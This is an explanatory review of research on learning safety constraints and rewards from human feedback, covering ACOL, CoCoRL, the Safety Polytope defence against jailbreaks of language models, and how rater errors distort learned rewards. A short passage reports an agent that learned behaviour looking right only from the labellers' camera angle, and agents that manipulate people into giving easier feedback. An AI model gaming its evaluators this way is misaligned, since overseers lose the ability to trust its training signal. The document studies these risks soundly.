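Suppose four controllers have rewards of 10, 8, 5 and 3. Once tests show that the second is safe, the last two no longer matter, and only the first needs more testing. Like IDRL, ACOL directs its tests at the options that could still change the final choice. It works in rounds, dividing each round's tests to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty among these options. When none are left, ACOL returns the safe option with the highest reward, which is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

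Lindner also proves a lower bound on the average number of tests that any method needs:

2 · log(1/(2.4δ)) · max [ u(x) / c(x)² ]

Here c(x) is the distance between an option's constraint value and the limit, and u(x) measures how uncertain that value remains for a given division of the tests. The maximum covers all options with at least as much reward as the best safe one. Halving an option's distance from the limit quadruples the number of tests needed to classify it.

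ACOL's bound has almost the same form, apart from logarithmic factors, but its maximum is over the options still uncertain in each round. The best option is not known in advance, so ACOL uses some early tests on options that turn out not to matter. In the worst case, both bounds are of order d/c², where d is the number of features and c is the smallest distance between any option and the limit.

### Results for ACOL

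In one artificial problem, only two options were close to the limit, and Lindner added more and more irrelevant ones. Uniform testing became slower, while the number of tests needed stayed about the same for both ACOL and an ideal method that knew the constraint in advance.

Another experiment shows how much ACOL gains from being allowed to test unsafe options. For comparison, Lindner adapted an existing approach that tests only options already known to be safe, but this approach got stuck in most of the problems because it could not reach the informative options. Even in a simple problem designed to avoid this, it needed many more tests than a greedy version of ACOL.

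In the driving simulator, the tests gave only safe or unsafe labels. The chance of an "unsafe" label rose in proportion to the constraint value, and a controller at the limit was labeled unsafe half the time. ACOL needed about 100,000 labels, the fewest of any method with a guarantee but far too many for people to provide. Lindner then made the confidence intervals narrower than the theory requires, which cut this to about 1,000. This removed the guarantee, but the greedy version still found the correct controller in every run as long as the intervals were not too narrow.

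With the narrower intervals, a simpler heuristic that always tests the uncertain option with the highest reward beat greedy ACOL on problems with randomly generated options. Greedy ACOL did as well or better in all the other environments. The heuristic still relies on ACOL's set of uncertain options, so its success mainly casts doubt on greedy ACOL's rule for choosing within that set.

ACOL learns only one linear constraint. In the driving tests, this constraint was a weighted sum of six rules, including staying on the road and keeping a distance from other cars. A car could therefore use up the whole allowance by breaking one rule, as long as it followed the other rules closely. Constraints are supposed to prevent this kind of trade-off. Lindner and colleagues expect that the theory can extend to several linear constraints that must all hold.

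### Later work on learning constraints

Most research in this area is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) define it as using experts' demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints they follow. Many methods still assume that the learner knows the expert's reward, including the one in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025). That method alternates between training a policy to maximise this reward under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint to separate the states the policy visits from those the expert visits. It thereby learns to classify states as forbidden when they would earn reward but the expert avoids them.

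A learner that knows the demonstrator's reward can be less cautious than CoCoRL. In the triangle example, if the learner knows that the demonstrator at (4, 0) wanted a high x and a low y, it can infer that something prevents x from going above 4, but it has no reason to think that a high y is unsafe.

When the demonstrations leave the constraints ambiguous, ICRL also tends to permit more than CoCoRL. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), ICRL looks for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations, whereas CoCoRL forbids everything they do not prove safe. The smaller set gives the agent more freedom, but the agent may break a rule that the demonstrations did not reveal.

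Other work is closer to CoCoRL's setting. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives guarantees for performance and safety even if the expert is suboptimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups experts by how they weigh several objectives and assumes that all groups obey the same hard constraints. In this model, no trajectory can break a hard constraint, whereas CoCoRL limits only the average over trajectories.

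*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) represents the constraint with a neural network, so the constraint need not be linear in given features. The method also uses only safe demonstrations. It learns from them how the system moves, then simulates nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward. Since the expert did not choose this behaviour, the method treats it as evidence of a constraint. In simulated robot tasks, it learned safer behaviour from less data than existing methods that work from fixed datasets. However, it makes a stronger assumption about the experts, who must be at least locally optimal, and its main version requires a known reward.

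None of these methods removes CoCoRL's need for demonstrations that are all safe. If an unsafe demonstration at (6, 0) were added to the triangle example, the hull would grow to include it, and CoCoRL would return it as the best policy for the reward 2x + y. Safety labels could help catch such mistakes. They could also make CoCoRL less conservative, since a few tests near (4, 4) would show that this point is safe. Lindner suggests combining his two algorithms this way, using demonstrations to build a first model and active queries to improve it.

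### Safety constraints inside language models

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) cites CoCoRL as a motivation for its method, Safety Polytope (SaP). Chen and Krause also co-wrote the CoCoRL paper. Like CoCoRL, SaP describes the safe region with a set of flat boundaries, but it places them in the space of a language model's internal activations.

These activations have thousands of dimensions, far too many for Quickhull. SaP therefore learns the boundaries of the safe region by training a classifier on texts labelled safe or unsafe. It also trains a small extra layer that turns the activations into more useful features, so nobody has to specify the features by hand. Before the model generates each new token (roughly a word or part of a word), SaP checks the model's activations. If they are outside the safe region, SaP moves them back inside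 with as small a change as possible.

Chen and colleagues trained SaP on the three most effective attacks for each model and tested it on nine. The table shows the average share of attacks that produced harmful output.

| Model | Without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. However, SaP often made Ministral-8B's answers incoherent under attack, so some blocked attacks did not end in a useful refusal.

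CoCoRL's safety theorem does not apply to SaP. CoCoRL limits expected totals over a whole run and permits only mixtures of behaviour known to be safe. SaP limits the activations at a single point in the text, and its learned boundaries can misclassify unsafe text as safe. Its classification accuracy was between 84% and 91%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SaP lacks a rigorous theory.

SaP needed about 20 to 30 boundaries to work well against attacks. In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) found that far fewer can be enough to recognise one type of harm at a time. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as features of which only a few are active at once. With these features, two boundaries per category worked best for 12 of 14 categories of harm on the model Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies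 of about 95% to 99%. These results cover only classifying texts similar to the training data, and the researchers left resistance to deliberate attacks for future work.

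## What the thesis assumes about the people who give feedback

An algorithm that learns from people needs a model of how their answers depend on what they want. Lindner's theorems hold only for people who fit that model, and he did not test whether real people do. In his experiments, all the feedback came from programs that followed much the same assumptions as the algorithms. The results therefore measure how well the algorithms work when the model of the person is roughly right.

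Lindner acknowledges in the conclusion that focusing on algorithms risks neglecting the human side of RLHF. He also expects a trade-off between the quality of people's answers and the mental effort needed to answer the questions.

### Four models of a person

| Algorithm | Assumed behaviour | Someone who does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| IDRL | Gives ratings and comparisons that are noisy but right on average | A rater who always scores fast driving too high |
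| AceIRL | Takes only optimal actions | An expert who sometimes makes a wrong turn |
| CoCoRL | Stays within every limit on average; for zero regret, is also optimal or Boltzmann-rational | A skilled driver who regularly speeds |
| ACOL | Says "unsafe" more often in direct proportion to the constraint value | A nervous passenger who calls safe driving unsafe |

For comparisons, the Gaussian process version of IDRL assumes a straight-line relationship. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the chance that a person prefers state a to state b is:

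P(a preferred to b) = (1 + r(a) − r(b)) / 2

With rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, the person picks the better state 65% of the time. If the person instead has a constant bias, IDRL cannot detect it. Its uncertainty does not depend on the answers, so contradictory answers reduce that uncertainty as quickly as consistent ones.

AceIRL tolerates mistakes the least of the four, because it treats every action the expert takes as optimal. Suppose an expert at a junction turns right towards the goal 99 times out of 100 and turns left by mistake once. The feasible set then contains only rewards that make both turns equally good, which excludes the expert's real reward. More data would only measure the 1% error rate more precisely. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a more general result by Skalse and Abate. In IRL, the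 assumption of an optimal expert is not robust to any error in the model of the person, while the Boltzmann model tolerates a fairly wide range of errors.

Suppose a controller should get an "unsafe" label 45% of the time, just within ACOL's limit of 50%. A nervous passenger who says "unsafe" ten percentage points too often raises this to 55%, so ACOL rejects the controller. Collecting more labels averages out random errors but doesn't correct this bias.

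### How errors distort a learned reward

The neural-network version of IDRL uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is also the usual choice for comparisons in RLHF. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of two clips of behaviour, the model gives:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The chance that a person prefers A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal and 88% when A's reward is higher by 2.

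Suppose the rater gets distracted and answers at random one time in five. If the true difference is 2, the rater picks the better clip in 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 80%, of comparisons. A learner that does not account for the random answers will estimate the difference as about 1.4, the value that would normally produce 80%.

This shrinkage can change which policy looks best, because large differences shrink by a larger factor than small ones. If all differences shrank by the same factor, the best policy would stay the same. The distracted rater picks the better clip at most 90% of the time, so the fitted difference never exceeds about 2.2. Suppose one route always leads to an outcome worth 2, while another leads to an outcome worth 6 half the time and otherwise to nothing. The second route is better, with an average of 3. If the rater compares each outcome only with one worth 0, the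 learner values the two outcomes at 1.4 and 2.2. It chooses the first route, because half of 2.2 is only 1.1.

Random errors are fairly easy to correct. Christiano and colleagues, who popularised learning from comparisons, assumed that 10% of answers were completely random. A learner recovers the true difference of 2 if its formula includes the right error rate.

Systematic errors are harder to handle. Suppose one answer is truly 2 points better than another, but the worse one sounds confident and raters unconsciously add 3 points for that. The better answer then seems 1 point worse, and raters pick it only 27% of the time. More comparisons make the learner more likely to learn the wrong ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence of such a bias from Hosking and colleagues, who found that people judging language models tend to favour assertiveness over factual accuracy, which is hard to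 check without outside help.

A common extension of the model multiplies all rewards by a rationality coefficient, β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at a high β the person almost always picks the best option. But no non-negative β can describe the raters in the last example, because the better option always has at least an even chance of being chosen. Researchers also cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards using the choices alone, because a reward difference of 2 with β = 1 gives the same choice probabilities as a difference of 4 with β = 0.5. To estimate β, they need feedback on a calibration task whose reward they already know.

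An agent in training can also learn to exploit people's errors. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an agent that learned behaviour that looked right only from the labellers' camera angle. They refer to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Casper, Lindner and others, for a fuller discussion of this danger and of agents that manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. They also list the paper among the critiques of the Boltzmann model.

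### The argument for more realistic models

In their 2022 position paper, Lindner and El-Assady argue that models of feedback should be personal, contextual and dynamic.

A personal model would account for a person's character and knowledge. Conscientious people may judge an agent differently from careless ones. An expert may be able to give a near-optimal demonstration. A novice cannot, but may still be able to judge the agent's behaviour with the right interface. A contextual model would include the setting and its social norms, since a doctor may check information from an AI system more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. A dynamic model would allow people to change as they learn, get tired or lose interest.

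Lindner cites evidence in the thesis that people's feedback tends to depend on how well the agent currently behaves. A teacher might praise a robot's first clumsy steps and later criticise the same steps. IDRL assumes that a state's reward stays fixed, so it would treat the change as noise.

Lindner and El-Assady list 18 research questions, half about people and half about the design of learning systems. They ask, for example, how cultural differences influence feedback, how much a system should trust an individual user, and how it can detect that a user's behaviour has changed. The last question is especially relevant to active learning, because an algorithm that chooses queries based on its uncertainty will choose badly if it gives too much weight to old answers.

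Lindner and El-Assady also discuss B-Pref, a benchmark that tests algorithms with simulated raters who make mistakes. Some make systematic errors, skip comparisons between very similar or very different clips, or give too much weight to what they saw last. Lindner and El-Assady consider this a promising step but object that the simulations are not based on research on cognitive biases or on human data. An algorithm could therefore do well on B-Pref by handling errors that people rarely make.

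The paper contains no experiment, so it does not establish how much better a realistic model would work. It also concedes that such models will probably make learning harder. It argues that existing research offers limited help, because neuroscience is too detailed for this purpose and psychology often asks questions that are too broad. The stated hope is that better models would eventually let researchers test small changes to an algorithm in simulation, without a new user study each time.

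### The case for simple models

Simple models of how people give feedback are popular partly because they are convenient. The Boltzmann model, called the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two options, has a simple formula that makes it easy to compute how to adjust the rewards to better fit people's answers.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan gave a more principled justification, which Kaufmann and colleagues summarise. If a person's choices fall short of the best reward by a certain amount on average, many patterns of choice are possible. The Boltzmann model is the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond that average. This is a good reason to use the model when researchers know nothing else about a person's errors, but a weaker one once they know that raters favour confident answers, because a model that leaves out this bias assumes that raters don't have it.

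The model also implies that adding options does not change the relative odds of the existing ones. This can fail when options are similar. Suppose a person can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right. If the learner's list contains one path on the left and three nearly identical paths on the right, the Boltzmann model predicts the person will go right 75% of the time. If the person goes left half the time, the learner wrongly infers that the left path is worth about 1.1 more than each of the others. Bobu and colleagues proposed a model that avoids this problem, in which the person first chooses a feature of the path and then a specific path. In their experiments, it described human feedback better than the standard model.

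More elaborate models of people can also go wrong. Milli and Dragan compared people who just try to do a task well with people who choose their feedback to teach the learner. A learner designed for teachers but used with people who are just doing the task always does worse than a learner with the opposite mismatch, so the simpler assumption is safer when researchers don't know which kind of person they have.

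### Measuring how people give feedback

Lindner and El-Assady later helped to build *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023), a tool for studying these questions. People can use it to rate, rank or correct behaviour, demonstrate a task or highlight important features. Researchers can switch each type of feedback on or off and record how people respond.

Metz and colleagues name six influences on the quality of feedback: its type, the task, the stage of training, and the person's personality, knowledge and mental effort. They suggest calculating β as a weighted sum with one part for each influence. Measuring the parts would take a lot of data, because five types of feedback, four tasks and three stages of training already make 60 combinations, even before counting differences between people. The approach also keeps the main weakness of β, which describes how noisy people are but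 not the direction of their biases. When Metz and colleagues published the tool, they had not yet run a large user study with it.

One of their proposals is to ask people the same question more than once. This would help to interpret the agreement rates that Kaufmann and colleagues collected from work on language models:

- Ziegler and colleagues asked people to choose the best of four texts, where guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their paid labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.
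- Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Researchers and labellers then agreed on 77% of comparisons between summaries, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%.
- Ouyang and colleagues screened labellers partly for agreement with the researchers. The chosen labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% agreement can be pure noise. If two people share the same reward function and each picks the better option 84% of the time, they will agree in about 73% of cases. But the same figure could come from two people who answer without any noise and have opposite preferences on 27% of the pairs. Repeating the questions would distinguish the two cases, because noisy people would often contradict themselves. IDRL learns a single reward function, so more answers would improve it if the raters are noisy, but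 would only produce a compromise if they truly disagree.

Other studies in the survey bear on IDRL's assumption that every type of question reveals the same reward. Bansal and colleagues found that preferences inferred from ratings differ significantly from those inferred from rankings. Knox and colleagues questioned whether people judge a clip by its total reward, since a car that starts near its goal can collect more reward than one that starts far away, even if it drives worse. They proposed a model in which people judge how far each decision falls short of the best one available. Policies learned with this model matched human preferences better, but the model requires the optimal policy, which the learner does not know.

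The choice of questions can also affect the quality of the answers. In a study with 27 participants, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain worked well. They argue that this method produces easier questions than an older active method. IDRL also uses information gain, but about the differences between policies. Its Gaussian process version assumes that every answer is equally noisy. It could therefore choose a comparison that is very informative in theory but too difficult for a person to judge.

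Experiments with people give some support to CoCoRL's assumption that demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational. CoCoRL applies the Boltzmann model to whole policies, while the more common version applies it to individual trajectories. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) compare the two versions in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. In their example, a commuter has taken route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. The trajectory version still predicts route B for the fifth day because past choices do not affect its predictions, whereas the policy version predicts route A because the four days are evidence of a habit.

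Laidlaw and Dragan tested both versions on people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The policy version predicted the players' actions far more accurately than the trajectory version, which in some environments was no better than random guessing. The policy version also adapted to a player within a single game of less than three minutes, and it did about as well as a model that had learned to imitate people from much more data.

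These results favour CoCoRL's version of the assumption, but Laidlaw and Dragan's task was easier in one respect, because they knew the reward the players were pursuing. Their model also has no constraints, so the experiment does not test CoCoRL's most important assumption, that every demonstrator is safe.
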